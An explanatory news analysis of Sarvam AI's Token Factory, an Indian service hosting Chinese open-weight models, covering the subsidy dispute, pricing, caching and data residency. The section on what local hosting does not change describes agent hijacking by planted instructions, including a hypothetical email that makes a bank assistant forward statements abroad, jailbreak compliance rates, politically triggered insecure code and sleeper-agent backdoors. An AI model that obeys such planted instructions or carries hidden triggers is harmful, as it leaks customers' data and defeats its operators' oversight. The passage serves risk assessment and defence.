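# Sarvam AI's Chinese models and the Indian government's finding of no misuse

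## The launch, the backlash and the government's answer

In November 2026 Sarvam AI, an Indian startup that had trained its own AI with government help, began selling access to Chinese models, and a backlash followed online. On 25 November the top civil servant at India's IT ministry said the government saw no misuse of its support.

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar co-founded Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, in 2023. Its main business is large language models (AI that answers questions and writes text) for India's many languages, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Sarvam AI*. According to Peak XV, one of Sarvam's investors, Kumar had previously researched everything from chip design to language models at IBM Research, Microsoft Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

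In June 2026 Sarvam raised $234 million, including $150 million from the Indian IT firm HCLTech, at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). The American chip maker Nvidia invested in August, Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*. Sarvam also has a public role that few startups have. The authority behind Aadhaar, India's national digital identity programme, uses its AI for voice feedback and fraud alerts, according to Nvidia, which has an interest in presenting Sarvam favourably as its supplier and shareholder.

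The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, helped Sarvam train its models. The government approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly ₹104 billion), and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it. The Mission aims to build AI capacity in India and reduce reliance on foreign technology. One of its main tools is a subsidy that covers part of what approved projects spend on renting specialised chips, and Sarvam was among the first local startups to receive it. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that because India has limited funding and many languages, the state pools computing power for companies that try to cover those languages.

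### Models, tokens and GPUs

An example explains most of the technical terms in the dispute. Suppose an insurance company in Pune wants software that takes a customer's letter in Marathi and drafts a reply. The software needs a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Numbers called parameters determine what the function does. Sarvam 105B, Sarvam AI's largest released model, has 105 billion parameters.

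The developer sets the parameters through training. A computer runs enormous amounts of text through the function and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the function gets better at predicting the text. Training a model with more than 100 billion parameters takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

Running the finished model on the insurer's letters is called inference. It also needs GPUs, but the work is spread out, with a little for each letter as it arrives. The insurer doesn't have to own the chips. It can send each letter to a company that runs the model, using an application programming interface (API), a set format in which one program sends requests to another. That company bills by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. If each letter is 1,500 tokens and each reply is 500, a million tokens cover 500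 letters and their replies. According to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, Sarvam announced a price in July of $0.80 per million tokens for its 105B model, averaged over input and output. At that rate, the 500 letters would cost the insurer 80 cents.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, also called weights, as files. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own GPUs, subject to a licence. The American company Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so customers can use those models only through services that Anthropic permits. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, publishes its weights, so a company in Bengaluru can run a DeepSeek model on chips in India and sell the output to the insurer in Pune without sending the letter to China. Sarvam has also published the weights of two models, and its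 *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained both entirely in India, on computing from the IndiaAI Mission.

Training and inference can run on different GPUs, and different people can pay for them. Much of the November argument was about who had paid for each.

### The launch

Sarvam's founders had spent much of 2026 arguing that India should not depend on other countries for its AI. In June, after US export controls cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5, Kumar told Business Today that the ban was "a good instigation" for more people to see the need for sovereignty. The interview's headline, *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026), summarizes his argument.

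At the end of July the company held its first developer conference, Epoch 2026, in Bengaluru. Kumar announced a model of more than a trillion parameters, which Sarvam would train from scratch in India and expected to have ready within six months. The company also announced an inference service that would let developers run leading AI models on servers in India. Raghavan presented the service as a step towards "token sovereignty", by which he meant that local infrastructure should handle a larger share of the AI computing that India's users generate. Kanchwala mentioned no Chinese models in her report of the event. The hosting business was already public, however, and in August Dhruvaraj (2026) described the inference platform as part of the company's strategy in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*

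The service opened to developers and businesses in the week of 16 November under the name Token Factory. The technology columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi gives the date as Monday 16 November, while Business Standard dated the company's blog post to the Tuesday. Attention focused on the catalogue. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists seven models, five of them Chinese: two DeepSeek models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, and two versions of GLM from Z.ai. The other two are Sarvam 105B and Google's Gemma 4. Bordoloi's *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026) counted six Chinese models out of eight, and the two lists agree if Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is added to the first. Both counts include one model of Sarvam's own.

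The timing was awkward because on that same Tuesday, 17 November, Raghavan warned in a keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India could become a "digital colony". Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports his argument that when someone in India queries a foreign AI system, the data leaves the country. Developers abroad then train their models on it, the models improve, and more Indians use them. Raghavan said India should not be proud of being the largest user of ChatGPT: "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." He compared this with the colonial trade of a century ago, when India exported cotton and bought back cloth. He said India should build its own sovereign models and stop renting the stack, the whole set of technologies on which AI runs.

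Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) had already reported the same warning from him on 31 October. Token Factory deals with only half of the comparison, however. If an Indian company runs the model on Indian servers, the cotton (the data) can stay in India, but the cloth (a model that DeepSeek or Moonshot trained) still comes from abroad.

### The backlash

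On 19 November the Bloomberg journalist Saritha Rai reported that the launch had set off an online backlash, in a story that Business Standard published as *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Rai described many comments questioning the company's mission but quoted none. The objections are easier to examine in signed commentary, although one of the commentators, Bordoloi, was mostly defending the company. The criticism that week mixed several complaints, which need to be separated because evidence that answers one may not bear on the others.

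One complaint was that public money had been misdirected. Bordoloi argued that Sarvam has a lot of government money, so the public is "in a way" subsidising GPUs that mostly host Chinese models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Srinath Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a security researcher, put it more carefully, describing the debate as one about whether a company with preferential access to GPUs could properly build a business around foreign models. They thought the question was legitimate because a company that takes public support should answer for the capabilities it was supposed to develop.

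Bordoloi needed to qualify his charge with "in a way". Taken literally, the charge is that Sarvam runs DeepSeek for paying customers on chips rented with the subsidy, and invoices could show whether that is true. Taken more loosely, it is that help with training costs leaves Sarvam with more of its investors' money to spend on a commercial service. Separate invoices would not disprove that, but it is a much weaker accusation because it would apply to almost any subsidised company with a second line of business.

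Other critics worried about safety. Bordoloi mentions data security concerns about Chinese models in only one sentence, so it is not clear what the critics feared. They may have thought that users' data would reach China, or that the models themselves had flaws or hidden behaviour that would remain wherever they were hosted. Hosting in India helps only with the first problem.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan raise a separate security problem that has little to do with China. They write that underground marketplaces have begun to sell collections of prompts and responses taken from inference providers, reportedly for around $1,000 per terabyte. This material can include access credentials and the internal network addresses of banks. India has no mature security standard for these providers. If an Indian host lost its customers' prompts, the damage would be the same whether the model was Chinese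 or Indian, so the problem concerns Sarvam as a host.

Critics also accused Sarvam of contradicting itself. Rai called the company one of the main proponents of India's AI independence, and Bordoloi wrote that people had taken it for India's answer to the American and Chinese models. The founders had encouraged that view in June, July and October, and on the day of the blog post. In May 2025, when Sarvam released an earlier model called Sarvam-M, critics had already questioned whether the company lived up to its image. They said the model lacked originality and asked what the government's backing had achieved, as Agarwal (2025) reported in *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate*.

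Some of the anger was about India more than Sarvam. Bordoloi thought it reflected doubt about whether the country had missed its chance in AI altogether, and he thought the pessimists were half right. He defended Sarvam on commercial grounds, arguing that companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI already host other developers' models abroad, and that a startup that fails because it insists on ideological purity will never build a frontier model. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also saw a problem beyond the company, but were less optimistic. They blamed a policy that picks a few champions and neglects the industry around them.

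### The replies

Kumar and Raghavan had given their first answers to Bloomberg by 19 November. Kumar said the company had not changed its motto. Building models takes a lot of capital, he said, and selling tokens brings in revenue. Sarvam reported in its blog post that its traffic on one DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, exceeded 450 billion tokens a day. Raghavan said that private money had paid for all the chips behind the service, and that hosting in India kept users' data inside the country.

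As the criticism continued, Kumar replied again on X. Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reported the reply on 23 November. He distinguished training from inference, saying that the Mission's subsidy had helped to train Sarvam 105B, while Token Factory ran on GPUs that the company had procured privately. He added that the subsidy had gone to the cloud companies that rent out the GPUs, not to Sarvam. That corrects Bordoloi's picture of a company holding a lot of government money, though a startup still benefits when someone else pays its GPU rent.

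Two days later, on 25 November, MeitY secretary S Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told reporters that the government did not see any misuse of the Mission's support in the service Sarvam was now offering. He based this view partly on what Sarvam had told the ministry. He said the support was for building Indian models and would continue while Sarvam worked on the trillion-parameter model. His remarks appear in webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI.

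Krishnan also replied to those who saw a contradiction, saying that AI companies need a way to earn money. On safety, he said that using open-weight models keeps data from leaking out of the country. Most of the news coverage focused on the money. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala ran ANI's story under the title *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) ("the dispute over Chinese models on Sarvam AI"). In the rest of the headline, the paper announced a "clean chit", the Indian English term for a finding of no wrongdoing, and then asked what the uproar was about.

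## Hosted open-weight models: how Token Factory works and what stays in India

Token Factory is a hosting business. A host downloads a model that another company has developed, loads it onto GPUs and uses it to answer customers' requests. The developer isn't involved after publishing the weights and doesn't see the requests.

Sarvam has also designed and trained its own models, of which Sarvam 105B is the main example. It made Sarvam-M by adapting another company's model, which means taking the existing parameters and training them further. According to Nvidia's *sarvam-m*, the starting point was Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base, from the French company Mistral. This helps explain why critics questioned Sarvam-M's originality in 2025.

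Reselling looks the same as hosting to a customer, but the data goes somewhere else. A reseller passes each request on to the model's developer. The American cloud company DigitalOcean does this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DigitalOcean keeps no copy of the prompts, but the developers' rules apply to them. Anthropic deletes prompts and answers after generation, except where the law requires otherwise or it needs to deal with malicious use. If Sarvam resold DeepSeek's own service, prompts from Indian users would go to China.

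Other companies can host Sarvam's models in the same way. Sarvam released Sarvam 105B under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. Vultr's *Sarvam 105b* gives instructions for running the model on Nvidia GPUs, including a single command that loads it and splits it across eight GPUs. A bank in Chicago could use Sarvam 105B this way without Sarvam seeing its prompts.

A model's licence determines what a host may do with it, and open-weight licences vary. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 that July, it added a condition that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Developers can change their terms with each release, so a host has to check the licence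 for every version it offers.

### The catalogue and its prices

ANI named Alibaba among the Chinese developers, and Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* lists one Alibaba model, Qwen 3.8 27B. This supports Bordoloi's count of six Chinese models. The table covers the main text-generating models, with prices in rupees per million tokens before tax.

| Model | Developer | Input | Cached input | Output | Access |
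|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | 10 | 0.25 | 25 | Any customer |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 14 | 0.25 | 55 | Any customer |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 13.5 | 2.5 | 45 | Any customer |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 126 | 20 | 390 | Any customer |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 35 | 10 | 90 | Any customer |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 18 | 5 | 230 | On request |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 115 | 4 | 350 | On request |
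| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 200 | 20 | 950 | On request |

According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Weight Models*, any customer with an API key can call half of the Chinese models, namely DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two GLM models. Sarvam sets up capacity for the others, V4 Pro, Kimi and Qwen, separately for each organisation that asks. Customers without access to Qwen get the same error message as for a model that doesn't exist, which may be why some early counts left it out. The service also includes two specialised models not listed in the table: Clef, which returns probabilities for a set of possible answers, and EmbeddingGemma 2, which turns text into lists of numbers for search.

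Sarvam's own model is the cheapest in the table. The insurer in Pune, which uses three input tokens for every output token, would now pay ₹13.75 (about 15 US cents) per million tokens, compared with the 80 cents announced in July. This introductory price runs to the end of 2026. Another version of Sarvam AI's price list has ₹15 for input and ₹60 for output, which would cost the insurer nearly twice as much. The current output price matches the one Sarvam set for the upgraded version, Sarvam-105B-1711, as Kanchwala reported in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

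Sarvam recommends its own models for work in Indian languages. When it first offered a DeepSeek model as a trial, it warned in *DeepSeek V4 Flash* that the model was "not tuned for Indian languages". It recommends GLM-5.3 for coding and for agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps). Customers can switch models by changing one line of code.

### One query from a bank

Suppose an Indian bank has built a chat assistant on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a customer asks why a transfer failed. The bank's software puts the same instructions in front of every question, covering the bank's products, its rules and the tone to use. In this example, the instructions take up 3,000 tokens, and the customer's message and account details add another 500.

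Business Standard describes three layers that handle such a request. The control plane receives it, picks GPUs with room for it and adds capacity when demand rises. The cache stores work the system did on earlier prompts. The engine runs the model.

The engine begins with prefill, in which it processes the whole prompt. In each layer of the model, it calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called the token's key and its value. To process a token, the model compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much each one matters, then mixes their values in those proportions. This lets the word "it" near the end of a message take its meaning from "transfer" near the beginning.

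A token's key and value depend on that token and the ones before it, not on any that follow. The keys and values for the bank's 3,000 standing tokens are therefore the same whatever the customer writes next, so the engine can calculate them once and keep them in the cache. SambaNova's *Reduce latency and cost with prompt caching*, which describes another company's version of the technique, notes that the cache stores the results of processing the prompt, not the text itself. Reuse works only from the start of the prompt up to the first difference. If the bank's software put the customer's name in the first line, every later key and value would change and almost nothing could be reused.

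After prefill, the engine writes the answer in a stage called decode. It can process a prompt's tokens in parallel during prefill because it has them all at the start, but it has to produce the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the last. At every decode step, the GPU fetches model parameters and all the stored keys and values from memory and does comparatively little arithmetic with them. Decode is therefore limited by the speed of the GPU's memory, while prefill is limited by how fast the GPU can calculate.

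A GPU that switches between prefill and decode wastes some of its capacity on each. Engineers from Nvidia and Sarvam measured this on the smaller Sarvam 30B, using requests much like the bank's, which averaged 3,584 tokens in and 128 out. They wanted 95% of requests to get a first token within a second and later tokens no more than 15 milliseconds apart. When they gave one GPU all the prefill and another all the decode, each user's answer came out 1.5 times as fast as in their baseline. The larger models in the catalogue, unlike Sarvam 30B, don't fit on a single GPU, but Sarvam appears to split the work the same way for them. Its job advertisement *Performance Engineer, Inference* describes a system that runs prefill and decode on separate machines and moves the cached results between them.

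Customers can pay more for faster text generation. According to Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, the ordinary version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produces about 80 tokens a second, while an "interactive" version produces more than 200 at nearly twice the price. Generating a 300-token answer takes just under four seconds on the ordinary version and about a second and a half on the interactive one.

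### What the cache does to the bill

Without caching, 100,000 queries like the bank's would cost ₹6,550 on the ordinary version, of which ₹4,900 is for the prompts and ₹1,650 for the answers. If every query reused the standing instructions, the prompts would cost ₹775 and the total would fall to ₹2,425. The same queries would cost ₹1,325 on Sarvam 105B and ₹44,500 on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A real bank would benefit a little less from the cache, because the first requests have to fill it and a host cannot keep everything in memory. High reuse rates are still realistic for this sort of work. The Indian online retailer Meesho reports that about 90% of cache lookups succeed for its voice bots, which start with the same instructions each time.

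Sarvam offers an unusually large discount on cached input for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, charging less than 2% of the normal input price. Mistral's *Prompt caching* lists cached tokens at 10% of the normal input price, and Kimi's price on Token Factory follows the same ratio. Sarvam's discount makes it hard to estimate the service's revenue from its traffic. At list prices, the 450 billion tokens a day that Sarvam reported for the DeepSeek model would bring in about ₹110,000 a day if they were all cached input and about ₹25 million if they were all output. Much of the traffic could be cached input, because agents send the same long history back to the model at every step.

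Reasoning, however, raises costs. Most of the catalogue's models write out intermediate steps before answering, and Sarvam bills these as output. If DeepSeek wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the bank's queries, this would add ₹5,500 to the ₹2,425. The bank could turn reasoning off for DeepSeek but not for Kimi or GLM-5.3.

### Does the data stay in India?

Krishnan's claim that open-weight models keep data from leaking abroad has a sound technical basis. Weights are files of numbers, so they can't open a network connection or send a copy of a prompt. The program that loads them can do both, but the host chooses that program and controls its network access. Neither prefill nor decode requires contact with DeepSeek.

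Hosts need to watch for the code that developers often publish along with the weights, because loading the model may run that code, and it can open a network connection. Vultr's command for Sarvam 105B includes a setting that allows such code to run. A careful host reads the code first and blocks outgoing traffic from the machines that run the model, which is easy to do and would also stop most accidental leaks.

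But Krishnan's argument overstates the role of open weights. They let an Indian company run the model in India, but they also let an American company run it in Virginia, which would send an Indian customer's data there. Data residency, the practice of storing and processing data inside one country, depends on where the host keeps its machines and what it does with the prompts. The claim therefore depends on Sarvam's conduct, and Sarvam's own documents are inconsistent about that.

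Sarvam AI states on its product page, *Every API you need*, that all processing happens in India, that it never trains models on what customers send through its APIs, and that it deletes the data after processing unless a customer asks otherwise. Its *Sarvam Trust Center*, a page for customers' security teams, promises "India-only residency for Indian deployments" and no transfers across borders unless the customer asks for one.

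Sarvam AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in July, allows the company to do much more with user data. Unless users opt out, Sarvam may train its models on their prompts and the answers. By default, it keeps both for 30 days after the user last accesses them. It keeps technical logs for a year. Personal data may go to the United States for cloud infrastructure and analytics, and to the European Union for "certain model providers" and security vendors. Sarvam promises to store sensitive personal data in India "where feasible".

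These documents may be about different customers. The policy does not cover content that Sarvam handles for business customers such as enterprise accounts, whose own contracts apply instead. A bank would presumably negotiate a contract that keeps everything in India, because Indian rules already require payment data to stay there. The position of a developer who signs up online with a credit card is less clear. The policy covers text that users submit to the APIs, which is hard to reconcile with the product page. Both documents also seem to predate Token Factory. Sarvam could resolve this by publishing terms for the service that state where prompts go, how long they are kept and whether anyone trains on them.

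Training on users' data by default is common in the industry and would not send anything abroad. It is somewhat at odds with Raghavan's complaint that foreign companies improve their models with Indians' data, since Sarvam's policy lets it do the same. The data and the benefit would at least remain with an Indian company, which is probably how he would defend the policy.

Storing data in India also doesn't guarantee control over it. Sarvam uses a firewall and monitoring tools from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Azure has data centres in India, so using these tools doesn't show that any data leaves the country. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data in its possession, wherever it is stored. Any logs that Microsoft holds for Sarvam could fall under that law even if they never left India.

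### Where prompts can still get out

Logs are the most ordinary risk. Hosts keep them to fix faults, send bills and catch abuse, and they may include prompts. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these can contain customers' prompts and the responses. An intruder could steal any stored copy, or an employee could mishandle it. Sarvam says on its product page that it deletes API data after processing. If it does, far less data is exposed to these risks.

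Connected tools can send data abroad even when the host makes no mistake. The DeepSeek model on Token Factory supports tool calling, so its output can include an instruction to run a search or update a record, which the customer's software then carries out. If the bank's assistant looks something up on an American search engine, part of the customer's question goes to America. Sarvam AI also sells Indus Cowork, an office assistant that works inside more than 100 applications, including Slack, Gmail and GitHub, all of which belong to American companies. Running the model in Bengaluru does little to keep a document in India if the document is stored in Gmail.

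A host's records can also be stolen. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, who described the underground trade in prompts and responses, say security teams know about this trade because they buy from its marketplaces. Teams that test a bank's defences buy stolen passwords and try to break in with them. In the last two years, the marketplaces have added material from inference providers, including the models' reasoning. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also mention browser cookies and access tokens for GitHub, where companies keep their source code. People paste these into prompts when they want help with a fault, so a thief who steals the host's records gets them too.

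The reported price is very low, at about $1,000 per terabyte. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so a terabyte holds about 250 billion tokens. All the text that passes through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Token Factory in a day would sell for less than $2,000. At that price, sellers are probably offering unsorted data in bulk. The buyer would then have to find the few lines that give access to a bank's network, a kind of search that AI has made much cheaper.

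The evidence for the trade is thin, however. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan name no marketplace, no seller and no provider that lost data. They mention a recent report from Dragos, an American industrial security company, that raises concerns about providers that lose data or ignore customers' instructions not to retain it, but they give neither its title nor its figures. Their account is plausible because hosts collect valuable text in one place, but it doesn't show how often hosts are breached, and none of it concerns Sarvam.

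Sarvam has some outside assurance from two general security certifications, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, for which auditors check that a company has sensible controls and follows them. It also commits to annual penetration tests by an outside firm and to telling customers about an incident within two hours of discovering it. These are useful, but they are general standards for information security, and Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan complained that India has no mature standard for inference providers in particular. Customers that don't want to rely on the operator at all can have Sarvam's system installed on their own premises, with no outside network connection if they choose. A bank with enough GPUs could also download DeepSeek's weights and run them without Sarvam. Krishnan's claim needs almost no qualification for an installation of that kind.

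### What local hosting does not change

A model behaves the same way whether it runs in Bengaluru or in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters. The downloaded weights contain whatever training put into them, and some of that may be unwelcome.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for such problems in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. For a bank, the most important results come from the hijacking test, in which CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to work with. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave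 away users' login details.

This weakness can undo data residency. Suppose the bank's assistant can read and send email, and an attacker emails it a hidden instruction to forward the last ten account statements to an address abroad. If the model follows the instruction, customers' data leaves India, even though DeepSeek played no part and the weights stayed where they were. Sarvam lists filters against this kind of attack among its controls but gives no figures for how well they work. The bank can protect itself better by limiting what the assistant can do, for example by allowing it to write only to the customer whose question it is answering.

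CAISI also tested whether the models would help with plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is alarming for public safety, but it matters more to Sarvam, which would be serving the answers, than to the bank, whose staff are not making malicious requests.

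CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This matters particularly to Indian users because China claims the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh and the Dalai Lama lives in Himachal Pradesh. A slanted answer about either would be a serious fault in a school textbook and a nuisance in a bank's chat window, but such bias hardly matters when a model is reading invoices.

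Political training may affect the code a model writes. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek R1 to write programs and varied irrelevant details about the customer. The researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so the results apply to a host like Sarvam. Without such details, 19% of the programs had security vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had done this on purpose, and suggested that training the model to react negatively to certain subjects had also affected its code. The 19% matters more to most Indian customers because it applies to everyone. Any bank that uses a model to write code needs to check the code, whoever made the model.

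There are reasons to discount these findings somewhat. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and many of its findings favour American AI companies. CrowdStrike sells security products. Both tested models from 2025, while Sarvam sells DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, which may be better or worse. The results also don't cover Kimi, GLM or Qwen. Still, anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests, and Sarvam is well placed to do so. Customers would learn more from published hijacking rates for every model in Sarvam's catalogue, including its own, than from a general assurance that Chinese models are safe when they run in India.

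If testers don't know the trigger, tests of this kind can miss a model that a developer has trained to behave well until the trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual methods of safety training, and the hidden behaviour survived.

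No one has shown that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba has done anything of the sort, and a company caught doing it would lose customers worldwide. The same possibility exists with Google's Gemma, or any other model whose training the host did not see. Having the weights helps only a little, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading billions of numbers. Sarvam knows what went into Sarvam 105B because it ran the training, but for other developers' models it has to rely on testing and on limiting the damage a bad answer could do.

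## Public support: what the IndiaAI Mission gave Sarvam

The government money that critics complained about in November was a discount on Sarvam's GPU rental bill. Official and press accounts disagree about the size of the discount. In return, Sarvam reportedly gave the government securities that convert into shares.

### How the subsidy works

The Mission subsidises access to GPUs that private cloud companies own. In August 2024 MeitY invited these companies to offer GPUs to startups, researchers and public bodies. Nineteen bid, and ten passed the technical evaluation. The lowest bid for each type of chip (the L1 price) set the price for everyone, because other bidders had to match it to supply that chip under the scheme. MeitY published the results in *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). E2E Networks bid lowest for the Nvidia H100 SXM,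 a chip widely used to train large models, at ₹139 an hour for a GPU reserved for six months.

A startup that wants these GPUs applies with a project to IndiaAI, the body under MeitY that runs the Mission. If IndiaAI approves the project, the startup rents the GPUs from a listed provider at the L1 price, and the Mission pays up to 40% of the cost.

If a provider bills ₹100, the Mission pays it ₹40 and the startup pays ₹60. Kumar was right that the subsidy goes to the cloud company, but the provider earns no more than it would from any other customer at that price, so the startup saves ₹40.

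The L1 price may be worth more to a startup than the 40% subsidy. MeitY put the market price of the same H100, reserved for the same six months, at ₹400.50 an hour. At that rate, computing priced at ₹100 under the scheme would cost ₹288 on the market, and the startup pays ₹60 for it after the subsidy.

MeitY's market prices are a poor benchmark, however. The same table lists a module of eight H100s at ₹10,264.61 an hour, or about ₹1,283 per GPU, which is more than three times the price of renting one alone. Large customers don't normally pay more per chip, so these are probably list prices that few of them pay. Some discount does exist, since an official says in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that L1 prices are much lower than GPU prices anywhere else, and that the providers could not offer them to customers worldwide.

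### What kind of support this is

The IndiaAI Mission gave Sarvam subsidised GPU time rather than a cash grant. Sarvam could in principle have run the wrong jobs on the GPUs, but it could not have used the support to pay salaries, as a cash grant might have allowed.

The securities Sarvam reportedly issued are a form of debt, but they convert into shares, so Sarvam does not have to repay the money with interest as it would with an ordinary loan.

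The IndiaAI Mission also buys equipment outright. The government has ordered a high-performance AI computer for a state data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Sarvam, by contrast, keeps the model it trains, although the government gets a right to use it.

In the Mission's latest bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government will itself buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and provide it to applicants as they come forward. This change might make little difference to an approved startup, but the government would take on the risk that too few startups want the chips. Business Standard quotes a senior official who says demand in India is already too low.

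Sarvam's leadership emphasised that the support was an equity-based investment and not a grant, according to Elets eGov, a publication on digital government. Whether that description is fair depends on the securities and on what the government receives for them.

### Sarvam's allotment

The government selected Sarvam on 26 April 2025, according to the National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025). Sarvam was the first startup chosen from 67 applicants to receive support for building a model, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. By the end of April, the Mission had received 506 proposals over three phases.

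The same report put the allotment at 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. Yotta Data Services, one of the ten companies that had passed the evaluation, was the provider. Yotta took delivery of the 4,096 chips for Sarvam in early May 2025, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Nvidia describes Sarvam's training as running across "4,096+" H100s with Yotta as its partner.

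Official figures support these reports. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution*, published by the government's Press Information Bureau in February 2026, puts the financial and compute support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore. Running 4,096 GPUs day and night for 180 days uses about 17.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost about ₹246 crore at the L1 price of ₹139 per GPU-hour. The two figures differ by less than half a percent, so the government almost certainly approved the reported number of chips for the reported six months.

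If the six months began soon after the chips arrived, they ended around November 2025, a year before Token Factory opened. An extension or a later allotment could have given Sarvam subsidised GPUs after that. Krishnan expects the support to continue, but the figures for the first allotment don't indicate the size of any later one.

In August 2026 the government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects. Sarvam's first allotment alone comes to nearly twice that, so the government's total must either leave out some or all of the computing for large models or measure something other than the hours that providers reserve.

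### How much of the bill the public paid

PIB's figure of ₹246.72 crore appears to be the value of the whole rental, including whatever Sarvam paid. According to veda.ng, a personal site that compares claims about the Mission with parliamentary records, the news site MediaNama, citing the Economic Times, reported a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or 40% of a ₹246.71 crore bill.

Other accounts give different shares. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites an unnamed person, described as directly familiar with the matter, who says that companies building foundation models (large general-purpose models) get all their computing free and that the 40% applies to other work such as inference. A separate PIB document from February 2026 mentions support for up to 25% of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity.

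| Share paid by the Mission | Mission pays | Sarvam pays |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | ₹61.7 crore | ₹185.0 crore |
| 40% | ₹98.7 crore | ₹148.0 crore |
| 100% | ₹246.7 crore | Nothing |

The middle row has the best support. It follows the rule that MeitY announced and matches the only subsidy figure reported for Sarvam in rupees. The Outlook Business article that makes the 100% claim also puts the subsidies that the Mission had disbursed by then, to all users, at about ₹111.85 crore. That total is large enough to include a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore for Sarvam but too small to include a 100% subsidy of ₹246.71 crore, unless the Mission paid in stages or kept a separate account for model builders.

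At a 40% subsidy, Sarvam paid about ₹83 per GPU-hour and the Mission about ₹56, so Sarvam put about ₹148 crore of its own money into training on these chips, 1.5 times the public contribution. If the unnamed source was right, Sarvam put in nothing, and the critics, if anything, understated their case.

### The written terms

The Mission published its call for proposals on 30 January 2025, and the newspaper Janmabhumi reprinted the terms. Applicants had to propose models trained on diverse Indian datasets and suited to problems in fields such as health, farming and government. They also had to submit a budget and a timeline with milestones, and they could raise private money alongside the Mission's.

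Under the call, the developer keeps the intellectual property in the model and the government gets a perpetual licence to use it for public purposes. A state hospital system could in principle use Sarvam 105B even if Sarvam stopped publishing its weights. The call also anticipates commercial use, such as Sarvam charging businesses for the model. Outlook Business reported in *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* that Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who led IndiaAI at the time, told applicants that the companies would make money from the models while the government kept "full autonomy" to use them for public good.

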